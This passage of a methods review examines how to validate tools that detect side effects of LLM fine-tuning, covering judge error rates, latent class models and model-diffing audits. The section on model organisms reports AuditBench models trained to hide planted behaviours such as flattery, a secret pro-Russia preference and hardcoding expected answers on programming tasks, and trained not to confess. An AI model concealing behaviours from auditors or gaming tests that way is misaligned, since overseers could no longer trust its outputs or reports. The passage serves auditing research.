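A side effect is a difference between two models, so the judge's error rates also have to be the same for both. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the estimated difference can be badly wrong when they aren't. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers (Youden's J was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's). The table shows the estimates of Gemma's lead.

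| Method | Estimated lead (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++ | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Using one set of error rates made the estimate much worse than no correction. PPI++ starts from the average of the human labels for each model and uses the judge's verdicts only to adjust that average. It estimated the direction of the difference correctly, but its interval still excluded the true value.

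An intervention could easily change a judge's error rates. For instance, it might make a model give one-letter answers, which Llama Guard often misjudged in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' tests. Error rates estimated from the original model's answers would not account for this change, so researchers need separate human labels for the original and altered models.

### Correcting a correlation

When a tool gives scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, researchers usually report a correlation. The standard correction for measurement error, already applied to the invented matrix above, is Charles Spearman's correction for attenuation, published in 1904:

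corrected r = observed r / √(r_xx × r_yy)

Here r_xx and r_yy are the reliabilities of the two measures. Suppose a tool with a reliability of 0.90 correlates at 0.40 with the changes in benchmark scores. If those changes have a reliability of 0.33, as in the earlier example of difference scores, the corrected correlation is 0.73. If the two runs of the benchmark share half of their noise, their difference has a reliability of 0.67 and the corrected correlation is 0.52.

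The correction removes only random noise. A wrong answer key gives the same wrong result every time, so it doesn't lower reliability and the formula can't correct for it. Errors that the tool shares with the benchmark raise the observed correlation, and dividing by a number below 1 then raises it further.

A reliability coefficient can also mislead if it measures the wrong thing. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-item checklists, then calculated KR-20, a common reliability coefficient based on how well a test's items agree with each other. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for error-free verdicts. It was low because the checklist items had little to do with each other. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72 percent, Zhu raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68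 just by making the answers differ more in quality.

Putting this coefficient into Spearman's formula would correct for errors that the judge didn't make. The judge's total scores correlated at 0.921 with the correct totals. Dividing by the square root of 0.5223 would raise this to 1.27, which is impossible for a correlation.

### Estimating error rates without knowing the truth

Rogan and Gladen's correction requires the labels' error rates. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that researchers can estimate these rates without knowing the truth about any case if they apply two tests to two populations that have the disease at different rates.

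For a side-effect tool, the two tests could be the tool and the benchmark. The two populations could be categories after mild fine-tuning and categories after strong unlearning. The table shows invented results for 1,000 categories in each population.

| Verdict | Mild fine-tuning | Strong unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and benchmark both find an effect | 120 | 340 |
| Only the benchmark finds an effect | 120 | 180 |
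| Only the tool finds an effect | 100 | 120 |
| Neither finds an effect | 660 | 360 |

Each column adds up to 1,000, so only three of its numbers are independent, and the two columns together give six equations. The six unknowns are the prevalence in each population and the sensitivity and specificity of each test. If the tests make independent errors and their error rates are the same in both populations, the equations can be solved. Here the solution is prevalences of 20 and 60 percent, a benchmark with 80 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity, and a tool with 70 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity.

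A mirror-image solution, with affected and unaffected swapped, fits equally well. Researchers rule it out by assuming the tests are better than chance. One population is not enough, because it gives only three numbers for five unknowns. *Comparative diagnostic evaluation of real-time PCR and culture for detecting pathogens* fitted a two-test model to data from one set of wound samples, and the estimates changed with the calculation's starting values.

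Hui and Walter's example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine test. They used data from a school district, where they estimated that 2.7 percent of people had the disease, and a sanatorium, where they estimated 71.7 percent. They estimated that Mantoux missed 3.4 percent of cases and Tine missed 3.1 percent. The study that supplied the sanatorium data also reported results for 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis. The tests missed 3.0 and 3.3 percent of these cases, close to Hui and Walter's estimates. But this check is not independent of the sanatorium data, and it covers only missed cases, not false alarms. Hui and Walter also write that independent errors are a reasonable assumption when tests have "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test, but two skin tests hardly fit that description.

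Independence is also doubtful when a tool and a benchmark use the same LLM judge or the same prompts. If the tool in the example shared errors with the labels to the same degree as the one in the first table, Hui and Walter's method would overestimate both sensitivities, putting the tool's at 78 percent instead of 70 and the benchmark's at 90 instead of 80. This error could not be detected from the data, because six unknowns can fit six numbers exactly even when the assumptions are wrong.

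Assuming constant error rates is no safer, since strong unlearning tends to cause larger drops, which are easier to detect. Suppose the benchmark catches 60 percent of the effects of mild fine-tuning and 90 percent of the effects of strong unlearning, while the tool catches 50 and 80 percent. Even with independent errors and an unchanged specificity of 90 percent, the method would estimate the prevalence after mild fine-tuning at 6 percent when it is actually 20. It would also estimate the tool's sensitivity at 83 percent, higher than the true value in either population.

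Hui and Walter's method is an early example of a latent class model, which treats the true state of each case as an unobserved variable and estimates it from several tests. Using more tests leaves some data for checking the model's assumptions, but these checks work poorly. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated 504,000 data sets with four tests, two of which made correlated errors. Models that ignored the correlation typically overestimated the sensitivity of those two tests, with a median error of 9.4 percentage points. The most common check, a plot of unexplained correlations, identified the correct pair only 12.1 percent of the time and wrongly suggested a correlation between the other two tests 64.9 percent of the time.

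Researchers can add correlated errors to the model, but they have to decide how the errors are related. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cite studies in which models with different assumptions fitted the data well but gave different estimates of sensitivity and specificity.

A panel of LLM judges has the same problem, because its members may share biases. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) fits a latent variable model to such a panel and uses the true labels only to evaluate the results. It describes the latent variable as a preference the judges share, so if every judge favours long answers, that bias becomes part of the estimate. Asking one judge repeatedly doesn't solve the problem. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that its smallest model accepted 78.6 percent of wrong answers, so a majority vote over repeated verdicts would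 usually accept them too.

### Composite references and re-checked disagreements

A simpler approach is to combine several imperfect tests into a composite reference using a fixed rule. The composite's accuracy depends heavily on the rule. MacLean, Kohli and colleagues studied composites of four tests for tuberculous meningitis in *Bayesian latent class analysis produced diagnostic accuracy estimates that were more interpretable* (2022). Counting a patient as ill after one positive result had an estimated sensitivity of 95.0 percent and specificity of 88.3 percent. Requiring all four results to be positive raised the specificity to 100 percent but lowered the sensitivity to 17.8 percent. These estimates come from a latent class model, so they depend on its assumptions.

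Researchers could combine three sets of labels for side effects, perhaps from a benchmark, an LLM judge and human raters. If each set has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent, their errors are independent, and the prevalence is 20 percent, the three obvious rules for combining them give these results.

| Rule for "affected" | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) | Apparent accuracy of a perfect tool (%) |
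|---|---|---|---|
| At least one set of labels | 99.2 | 72.9 | 78.2 |
| At least two | 89.6 | 97.2 | 95.7 |
| All three | 51.2 | 99.9 | 90.2 |

The majority rule is better than a single set of labels, which gave a perfect tool an accuracy of 88 percent. But much of the improvement disappears if the three sets contain the same errors. The majority vote also has to exclude the output of the tool being tested, or the tool is partly scored against itself. Medical researchers call this incorporation bias, and it is a form of criterion contamination.

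Researchers with a limited budget sometimes re-check only the cases where the tool and the benchmark disagree, which is called discrepancy analysis. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues say that it is typically not recommended because it gives biased estimates. The tool's measured accuracy can rise but never fall, because a re-check that supports the tool turns an apparent error into a correct prediction, while one that supports the benchmark changes nothing. Errors that the tool and the benchmark share stay hidden because nobody re-checks them.

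In the first example, the tool with unrelated errors disagrees with the labels on 220 of the 1,000 categories. Human experts who re-check these without error find that the tool was right in 100 of them. This raises its apparent accuracy from 78 to 88 percent, slightly above its true accuracy of 86 percent. For the tool with shared errors, apparent accuracy rises from 83 to 90 percent, although its true accuracy is also 86 percent. Tossing a coin to settle each of the first tool's 220 disagreements would raise its apparent accuracy to about 89 percent, so an improvement after re-checking is not evidence that the tool was right.

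Medical researchers still use the method. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports that the test's agreement with the reference on positive cases rose to 95.3 percent after researchers investigated 62 disagreements. In the more careful *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a third test supported the new test in 55 of 86 disagreements, but the researchers did not change any results because the third test could not establish which result was correct.

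Checking some of the agreements as well removes the bias if the checks are accurate. Experts could check all 220 disagreements and a random quarter of the 780 agreements (195 cases), which takes 415 checks instead of 1,000. On average they would find five shared errors in that quarter, which implies about 20 among all the agreements. Subtracting these lowers the estimated accuracy from 88 percent to the correct 86 percent. The experts should not see the tool's or the benchmark's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* used a labelling form that showed the judge's verdict, and acknowledges that this draws human labels towards it.

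## What can be tested without a benchmark?

Better labels still cover only the categories that somebody thought to put in a benchmark. Pope and colleagues' auditing method instead compares the free-form responses of two models. A language model describes how the responses differ, and the method keeps the descriptions that help another language model tell which of the two compared models wrote each response. The method needs prompts but no benchmark labels.

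### Telling two models apart

The prompts come from three existing collections. Persona has 135 categories, such as agreeableness, with 1,000 statements each, and the models discuss whether they would make each statement. TruthfulQA has 817 questions about common misconceptions. BOLD has 23,679 openings of Wikipedia sentences for the models to finish. The researchers treat each Persona category as one context and group the other prompts by meaning, into 15 contexts for TruthfulQA and 50 for BOLD.

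Both models answer the same prompts in at most 112 tokens. For each context, GPT-5 reads 20 responses from each model and describes the difference. An LLM judge, Qwen3-Next-80B, then receives this description and one response to a prompt GPT-5 did not see. The judge is not told which model wrote the response. It rates from 0 to 100 how well the response fits the description of the original model.

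The AUROC measures how well these ratings separate the two models' responses, and a useless description scores 0.5. Pope and colleagues test whether each AUROC is above 0.5 and use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false discoveries to 5 percent. They call the descriptions that pass "validated". Producing and testing each description costs about nine cents, or about $18 for the 200 descriptions of one intervention.

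### Planted personas

The researchers tested whether the method finds a known difference by planting one. They told Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to answer as someone with a particular trait, such as a believer in Hinduism or an opponent of immigration, and compared its responses with those of the same model without the instruction. They did this four times for each of 36 personas. They did not count the prompts about the planted persona, which left 35 contexts. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether each validated description named the persona.

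In all 144 runs, at least one description named the persona. On average, 65 percent of the contexts produced such a description, but the rate ranged from 88 percent for wanting to influence the world to 10 percent for opposing LGBTQ rights, a role the model seemed to resist playing. At 10 percent, only three or four of the 35 descriptions name the persona, and an auditor who did not know the answer would have to pick them out from about 31 others, so finding the persona "in every run" is a lenient standard.

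Descriptions that missed the persona still had an average AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for those that named it, so a description can leave out the most important difference and still separate the models very well. One description in the paper is that the original model speaks as a neutral AI and the altered model answers from a Hindu viewpoint. The first half alone would probably be enough to tell the two models apart, and it would fit almost any of the 36 personas.

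"Validated" therefore means only that the description helped this judge recognise the models. Pope and colleagues point out that it does not mean every clause is accurate or explains why the models differ. Many descriptions combine several differences, and the judge may rely on just one, so researchers could test each clause separately. They could also give the judge a description of an unrelated pair of models, to see how well the judge separates the responses without the right description.

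People do not always agree on whether a description names a persona, either. Two of the paper's authors labelled 60 descriptions, half of which Gemini had counted as matches. Cohen's κ measures their agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

One author agreed with Gemini on 83 percent of the descriptions. For that pair κ, which corrects for the 50 percent agreement expected by chance, is 0.67. The other author agreed with Gemini on 77 percent (κ = 0.53), and the two authors agreed with each other on 77 percent (κ = 0.55). These values are moderate, and Gemini agreed with the authors about as well as they agreed with each other. But all three agreed on only 41 of the 60 descriptions, so the 65 percent recovery rate depends on many debatable decisions.

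### Three real interventions

Pope and colleagues then applied the method to three altered Llama models. Developers had trained the first on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 (a process called distillation). The researchers had edited ten facts in the second. Developers had tried to make the third unlearn Harry Potter. The table gives averages over three runs. "AUROC elsewhere" is the score on contexts other than the one GPT-5 described.

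| Intervention | Prompts | Differences proposed | Validated | AUROC in the same context | AUROC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Persona | 135 | 108 | 0.740 | 0.686 |
| | BOLD | 50 | 25.3 | 0.703 | 0.636 |
| | TruthfulQA | 15 | 12.7 | 0.707 | 0.661 |
| Knowledge editing | Persona | 135 | 41.0 | 0.626 | 0.571 |
| | BOLD | 50 | 37.3 | 0.709 | 0.608 |
| | TruthfulQA | 15 | 12.7 | 0.705 | 0.681 |
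| Unlearning | Persona | 135 | 0 | – | – |
| | BOLD | 50 | 10.0 | 0.588 | 0.551 |
| | TruthfulQA | 15 | 0.67 | 0.578 | 0.536 |

Knowledge editing gives the clearest case of a benchmark missing side effects. The standard Persona score compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the model's first word. After the edits, it changed by only about 1.5 percentage points on average, yet the method validated about 41 of 135 differences on the same categories. For neuroticism, the score moved by half a point, but the written responses changed from sympathetic personal stories to diagnoses and rating scales.

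The content of some responses is even stronger evidence than the counts. The edited model often brought up Albanian, Belarusian or Soviet politics and described American entertainers as exiles or political prisoners. One of the ten edits had made Tirana, the capital of Albania, the answer to where a man was living when he died. GPT-5's instructions contained nothing about the edits, so it is hard to attribute this match to chance.

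The distillation results show that AUROC and the Persona score measure different things. Agreement with statements against LGBTQ rights fell by 32 points, and the matching description had an AUROC of 0.73. Agreement with narcissistic statements rose by only 4 points, but the AUROC was 0.90, because the distilled model analysed the statements step by step while the original endorsed or rejected them bluntly. Across the categories, the size of the score change barely correlated with the AUROC. Pope and colleagues conclude that the two methods complement each other, but an AUROC of 0.90 on narcissism prompts does not show whether the model became more narcissistic. The distillation was also meant to teach step-by-step reasoning, so many of the 108 validated differences are probably not side effects.

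For unlearning, the two methods disagreed in the opposite direction. The Persona score for utilitarianism fell by 9 points, about six times the average change after knowledge editing, but the method validated no Persona differences. Pope and colleagues treat this as a correct negative result, although nobody knows whether the model's views on utilitarianism changed. On BOLD, the method found that the altered model left more sentences unfinished and gave vaguer or less accurate answers. None of its descriptions mentions Harry Potter, so the method detected damage outside the unlearning target.

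The numbers of validated differences are not directly comparable, because the judge gave 120 ratings per description for distillation, 200 for knowledge editing and 400 for unlearning. With more ratings, smaller differences become significant. On BOLD, the weakest validated difference had an AUROC of 0.61 for distillation and 0.57 for unlearning. With only 120 ratings per description, the researchers would probably have missed most of unlearning's effects.

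The results also depend on the judge. When Pope and colleagues replaced Qwen with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the number of validated differences fell from 88 to 42 for knowledge editing and from 10 to 1 for unlearning. With GPT-5-nano, the totals were 50 and 2. A judge that isn't shown which model wrote a response is much more likely to miss a real difference than to report a false one, so the lower totals do not refute Qwen's. Still, the evidence about unlearning depends almost entirely on one judge.

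### Models trained to hide something

Prompted personas are a poor imitation of fine-tuning, so researchers also train models, called "model organisms", to have a known behaviour. They then check whether a tool can find that behaviour, which serves as the label a benchmark would otherwise provide.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides one large set of models with planted behaviours. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it, and used two methods to train the model not to confess, which produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2). An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, with or without an extra tool, and submitted ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was correct,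 and wrong guesses were not penalised, so the success rate resembles recall and is a poor measure of false alarms.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, which has the model continue a wide variety of raw texts, raised this to 58.0 percent. Tools that read or change activations helped with one group of models, raising the rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. These models were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, the same tools did slightly worse than chat.

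A tool can also find good evidence that its user fails to use. One of the models cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing in the expected answers. A tool that lists active features, much as MNEME does, returned a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent using it kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Developers should test a tool together with the person or agent who will read its output.

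Planted labels can also be wrong. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check of 13 AuditBench models built on the smaller Qwen3-14B. A model passed if it showed its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts and the 95 percent confidence interval for its lead over the original model was entirely above 20 percentage points. Only seven passed. A tool that finds nothing in one of the other six may not be at fault.

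Even when the planted behaviour is present, the label doesn't cover what else the training changed. In one experiment in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), two methods compared a fine-tuned model with its original. Both missed the planted behaviour, an assumption that the user is female, but correctly reported that the model's responses had become shorter, less detailed and sometimes broken. The planted assumption never appeared in words in the responses they compared, so no method that read only those responses could have found it. Scoring against the planted label is another case of criterion deficiency, because it counts both methods as failures although they found real side effects.

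Success rates from different papers are also hard to compare. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that researchers have usually tested each detection method on models they built themselves, with their own measures of success.

### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

The main objection to these tests is that deliberate training on one narrow behaviour may leave a much clearer trace than an accidental change would. The main evidence comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which covers 33 models trained this way, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Comparing each model's activations with those of the original revealed the purpose of the training, even on unrelated text. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit for this reason.

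Pope and colleagues' results also fit the objection. Average AUROC was 0.94 for the planted personas but ranged from 0.58 to 0.74 for real interventions. Finding every persona is therefore weak evidence that the method can find effects as faint as those of unlearning.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested the objection more directly. They used seven training methods to plant the same behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models. They adjusted the training so that each behaviour appeared about equally often whichever method was used, which meant that any remaining difference in how easily a tool found it would come mostly from the training. The most realistic method worked the behaviour into the data for one stage of the model's original training, and the resulting models were usually among the hardest for tools to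 read.

They also trained new models on the outputs of the models with planted behaviours, so that the new models learned those behaviours too. One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Using it, an LLM investigator identified the behaviour in 41.1 percent of cases for the directly trained models and 16.3 percent for the models that had learned from outputs. Accidental side effects could be at least as hard to find as the behaviours learned from outputs.

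*Narrow Finetuning* recommends mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training to make planted behaviours more realistic, but that may not be enough. In Szablewski and colleagues' eight comparisons with the activation oracle, adding an equal amount of unrelated data made the behaviour harder to find in two cases and easier in two, and made little difference in the other four.

There is also evidence that unrealistic training can hide a behaviour. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting a behaviour often damages the model's other abilities. They tested the logit lens, a simple tool that translates activations into words, on 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models. Its success correlated at 0.76 with the models' MMLU accuracy, so it tended to work better on less damaged models. This counts against the assumption that a more realistic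 model is always harder to read, although a correlation for one tool across a few small models doesn't prove that the damage hid anything. The experiment with the female user also shows that an accidental effect can be easier to find than a planted one.

Tool developers therefore can't predict a tool's success rate on real side effects by lowering its success rate on planted behaviours by a fixed amount. They should plant each behaviour in several ways, make it appear equally often in each version, and report the results for each version separately. An average would hide, for example, that a tool works only on models trained on documents.

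### Models that have hardly changed

While planted behaviours test whether a tool finds what is there, negative controls test for false alarms. One negative control for Pope and colleagues' method is to compare a model with an exact copy of itself, since every validated difference would be false. With the false discovery rate controlled at 5 percent, no more than about one run in 20 should validate anything for each prompt collection. A higher rate would point to a fault in the procedure, such as running the two copies with different settings.

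Fine-tuning on harmless data is a more demanding control, because it changes the model without being expected to cause the side effect in question. Chen and colleagues used their six harmless datasets in this way to set a minimum size for a real effect:

τ = μ + Kσ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the increase after harmless fine-tuning. To choose K, they computed μ and σ from three of the six datasets and counted false alarms on the other three. They repeated this for all 20 possible splits and took the smallest K that kept the average false-alarm rate at or below 5 percent.

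Chen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, but the same calculation would work for how often a behaviour appears in free responses. The calculation's weak point is the small number of controls. One of the six harmless datasets was also part of the final test, and recomputing the limits without it changed 8 of the 426 test labels.

Another design compares the altered model with each control separately. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) describes a test of whether a change to a question matters more than rewording it without changing its meaning. It could be adapted to side effects by replacing the rewordings with harmless fine-tunes. Let pⱼ be the rate of a behaviour in harmless version j, and p′ the rate in the altered model. The test uses the distance to the nearest harmless version:

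T = min |p′ − pⱼ|

If three harmless versions refuse 88, 90 and 94 percent of dangerous requests and the altered model refuses 85 percent, T is 3 points. The tool should report a side effect only if T exceeds a limit set beforehand. However, just a few harmless versions may not cover the full range of ordinary variation.

Models with planted behaviours can also serve as controls for one another, without further training. Szablewski and colleagues took some of their tools' output for a model with one planted behaviour and scored it as if the model had a different one, to estimate how well a tool scores when it has found nothing.

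### Predictions made in advance

Researchers can also write down a tool's predictions, and the rules for scoring them, before anyone measures the outcome. *Reproducibility* (2025) argues that such preregistration lets reviewers distinguish a prediction from an explanation found afterwards, and notes that AI research venues do not require it. Chen and colleagues' forecaster used only information available before training, but they scored it on models they had already fine-tuned. A developer could register forecasts before fine-tuning a new model, then ask people to compare responses from the original and fine-tuned versions without telling them the forecasts or which version is which.

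The scoring rules need as much care as the predictions, because a prediction in words is easy to reinterpret. "Less helpful", for example, could describe shorter answers, more refusals or more mistakes. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) keeps its predictions, exact prompts, pass criteria and scoring programs in a file under version control, which records every later change. If the researchers find a mistake after the experiment, they leave the original file as it is.

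*Natural Ungrokking* (2026) lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable, so that a broken measurement doesn't count as a success or a failure. The researchers also trained models from three more random starts and set them aside, unexamined, for a later replication. People studying side effects could do the same to find out whether an effect comes from the intervention or only from one training run.

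It is even harder to adjust a method to fit models that don't exist yet. For *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), researchers publicly registered their procedure on 25 March 2026 and then ran it on six models released afterwards. A team validating a side-effect prediction tool could likewise commit to testing it on the next suitable models that appear on Hugging Face. The team should register with an outside body. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) contains 11 forecasts about future models, but acknowledges that the researchers kept the record themselves, so readers have to trust them about the date.

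Some side effects are easy to forecast, so the register should also include what a simple rule would have forecast. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) studied what else changes when researchers push a model's activations towards one behaviour. For the 10 percent of side effects forecast to be largest, its method got the direction right 68 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common direction. But the method was worse at finding the largest side effects than a list of the behaviours that usually shift most.

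## Does success on measured effects carry over to unmeasured ones?

A tool that predicts side effects would be most useful for effects that no benchmark covers, but researchers can usually score it only on benchmarked effects. Trusting the tool on unmeasured effects because of that score requires several assumptions, any of which may be false. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) proposes that educational testers check this kind of reasoning by writing out every step from a test score to the decision based on it, then looking for evidence for each step.

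*Validation of educational assessments* describes the steps from an exam performance to a decision. An examiner scores the performance, infers from the scores how well the candidate does in a test setting, infers from that how well the candidate would do in real life, and bases a decision on that conclusion. The table adapts these steps to side-effect tools.

| Step | Assumption | What would break it |
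|---|---|---|
| From the published score to true accuracy on measured effects | The benchmark labels are right, and the test models resemble the ones the tool will be used on | Noisy or wrong labels, errors that the tool shares with the labels, too few interventions |
| From measured effects to other effects | The signs that the tool relies on also appear when unmeasured behaviour changes | The tool has learned the topics, format or judge of one benchmark, or the new effect leaves different signs |
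| From accuracy to a decision | The tool's mistakes cost less than the testing it saves | A missed effect is very costly, or cheaper information would have been just as good |

Success on one effect can't make up for failure on another. A tool might be almost perfectly accurate about refusals but useless for detecting flattery.

The same intervention can have different side effects on different models. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* examined steering as a way to reduce social bias. Steering suppressed stereotypical answers in pretrained models, as intended, but it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models, and aggregate scores did not show the problem. A tool validated only on the pretrained models would not have been tested on this side effect.

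Cizek disagrees that the decision belongs in the chain. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, he argues that what a score means and whether people should use it are separate questions that need different methods. His distinction is useful here because a tool's predictions can be accurate without being worth acting on, but a developer still has to answer both questions.

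### The introspection adapter on new models and topics

Yoshida and colleagues came closest to testing the middle step directly. They trained their adapters on nine categories of harmful requests and kept four others for testing: financial harm, sexual content, copyright and political persuasion. They also set aside 12 of the Qwen models and 9 of the Gemma models.

They compared their Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter with a standard introspection adapter and two simpler methods. One always gives the most common label in the training data, and the other is a probe, a small classifier trained on the fine-tuned models' hidden states. Each figure below is an average of accuracy and macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for each label), and covers both model families and two versions of the task, one that asks only for the direction of the change and one that also asks for its size.

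| Version of the paper | New in the test | Most common label | Probe | Standard adapter | Delta-aware adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Models | 45.2 | 66.0 | 64.7 | 70.2 |
| Earlier | Topics | 30.0 | 49.3 | 50.0 | 51.3 |
| Earlier | Both | 29.7 | 46.4 | 49.5 | 50.0 |
| Latest | Both | 33.7 | 36.8 | 35.3 | 41.3 |

In the earlier version, both adapters beat the most common label by about 20 points when models and topics were both new. In the latest version, the delta-aware adapter leads by 7.6 points and the standard adapter by only 1.6, which puts it behind the probe. The versions use different LLM judges (GPT-5 mini and then GPT-5.6 Luna) and divide the models differently, so it isn't clear what caused the drop.

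The adapters' lead also looks larger in the averages than in accuracy alone, because always guessing the same label guarantees a poor macro-F1. In the earlier version, with new Gemma models and new topics, the delta-aware adapter predicted the direction correctly 49.3 percent of the time and the standard adapter 47.0 percent, compared with 43.2 percent for always guessing the most common label.

In the latest version's detailed results for Qwen, the delta-aware adapter got the direction right 72.6 percent of the time on new models, 66.9 percent on new topics and 56.3 percent when both were new. The last figure is based on only 48 labels, from twelve models and four topics, so its margin of error is about 14 points either way, and probably larger because labels for the same model are correlated.

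Yoshida and colleagues tested a variant of the adapter that received the original weights' output in both branches, without the correction added by fine-tuning. According to their formula, this variant should make the same prediction for every model built on Qwen, so it can only learn how each topic usually shifts. On new models and familiar topics, its accuracy was 60.6 percent, compared with 72.6 for the full adapter, but its macro-F1 was slightly higher (60.7 compared with 57.9). Much of the full adapter's success on familiar topics could therefore come from learning these usual shifts. With both new models and new topics, the variant's accuracy fell to 45.1 percent, 11 points below the full adapter's. That gap is the paper's best evidence that the adapter uses information from the fine-tuning that carries over to new topics.

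The results for free-form reports, which the paper presents as bar charts, are similar. Both adapters did better than the fine-tuned models without an adapter. The delta-aware adapter beat the standard one on precision in every setting, and on coverage in every setting except Gemma with new models and familiar topics. In the paper's one full example, about cyberattacks, the standard adapter's report scored 3 out of 5 and the delta-aware adapter's scored 5.

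Both of those reports begin with the statement that the model still refuses most direct requests for hacking help, which is probably true of many fine-tuned models. Researchers could measure how much credit such general statements earn by grading a report on one model against the reference reports for another.

### How new is an unseen category?

The unseen categories in this test differ from the seen ones only in topic. All four source benchmarks (StrongREJECT, HarmBench, HEx-PHI and AdvBench) measure compliance with harmful requests, and the same judge scores them all the same way. If fine-tuning makes a model more compliant in general, a tool that detects this can correctly predict the change in the political persuasion category without having learned anything specific to politics.

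Some of the training and test topics are also similar. The adapters were trained on questions about "scams and manipulation requests" and tested on questions about "financial exploitation or harm requests". Copyright is a harder test because the fine-tuned models became safer on it, on average, while becoming riskier in many other categories, so a tool that only tracked general compliance would often get it wrong. The researchers could check whether the adapter does more than this by predicting each unseen category from the model's average shift in the nine familiar ones. If the adapter did no better than those predictions, its success on new topics would come from a general shift in compliance.

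*Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* (2015) describes Kane's similar distinction for exams. We may be able to infer from a score how a student would do on other tasks that the same exam could have included, but concluding anything about the wider subject takes a further step. Another category of harmful requests, scored in the same way, is like another task on the same exam, while flattery, false confidence and lost medical knowledge belong to the wider subject.

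*Introspection Adapters* (2026) went further, testing one adapter, trained on six categories of behaviour, on four families of models whose behaviours and training methods differed from those of its training models. In AuditBench, the adapter reported the hidden behaviour at least some of the time in 50 of 56 models. This is better evidence that success carries over to new kinds of behaviour, but all of these behaviours were planted. "At least some of the time" is also a lenient standard, and the count doesn't include false alarms.

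### Holding out more than a topic

A stronger test would keep a whole benchmark out of the tool's training and tuning. Researchers could train an adapter on labels from three of the four benchmarks and test it on the fourth, after removing any requests that also appear in the other three. Success would show that the adapter hadn't just learned the quirks of particular prompts. The adapter could still have learned patterns in the judge's scoring, so the fourth benchmark should ideally have its own scoring method.

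To hold out a scoring format, researchers could train the tool on written answers graded by an LLM judge, then test it on the same requests in multiple-choice form. If the models and topics stayed the same, any drop in accuracy would come from the change of format. They should also run the test in the other direction, since a tool might learn more from one format than the other.

Testing a tool on a kind of side effect left out of its training comes closest to showing what a developer wants to know. For example, a tool trained on refusals and lost knowledge could be tested on flattery. The test set should include some models that became less flattering while their refusals weakened, and others that became more flattering while their refusals stayed the same. Otherwise, a tool that only measures general damage could pass. The introspection adapter's fixed answers cover only safety, so testing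 it on lost knowledge would require new labels or free-form reports.

Kearns used a design of this kind on his BIG-Bench Hard data, leaving out each of the 19 tasks in turn and estimating the models' abilities from the other 18. His average squared error on the test scores was 1.16, compared with 3.56 for a prediction from model size alone. But the error ranged from 0.08 for a task about penguins in a table to 5.88 for one called temporal sequences, so the average is little help in predicting how well the method would do on a new task.

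Kearns's test was also easier than predicting an effect with no benchmark. He used the lowest 80 percent of scores on each left-out task to learn how that task related to the abilities, then predicted the highest 20 percent. A developer without a benchmark would have no scores to learn from. All 19 tasks were multiple choice, so he didn't test whether the predictions carried over to another format.

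The number of kinds of side effect limits what such a test can show, however many models it includes. If a tool succeeds on all of five held-out kinds, it could still fail on up to 45 percent of other kinds, by the same calculation as for negative controls. With 16 kinds, the number in Chen and colleagues' forecasting test, the limit would be 17 percent. These limits assume that the tested kinds are a random sample. They aren't, because benchmarks exist for effects somebody has already thought of, and effects nobody has thought of may be harder to detect.

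### What the tool adds to cheaper information

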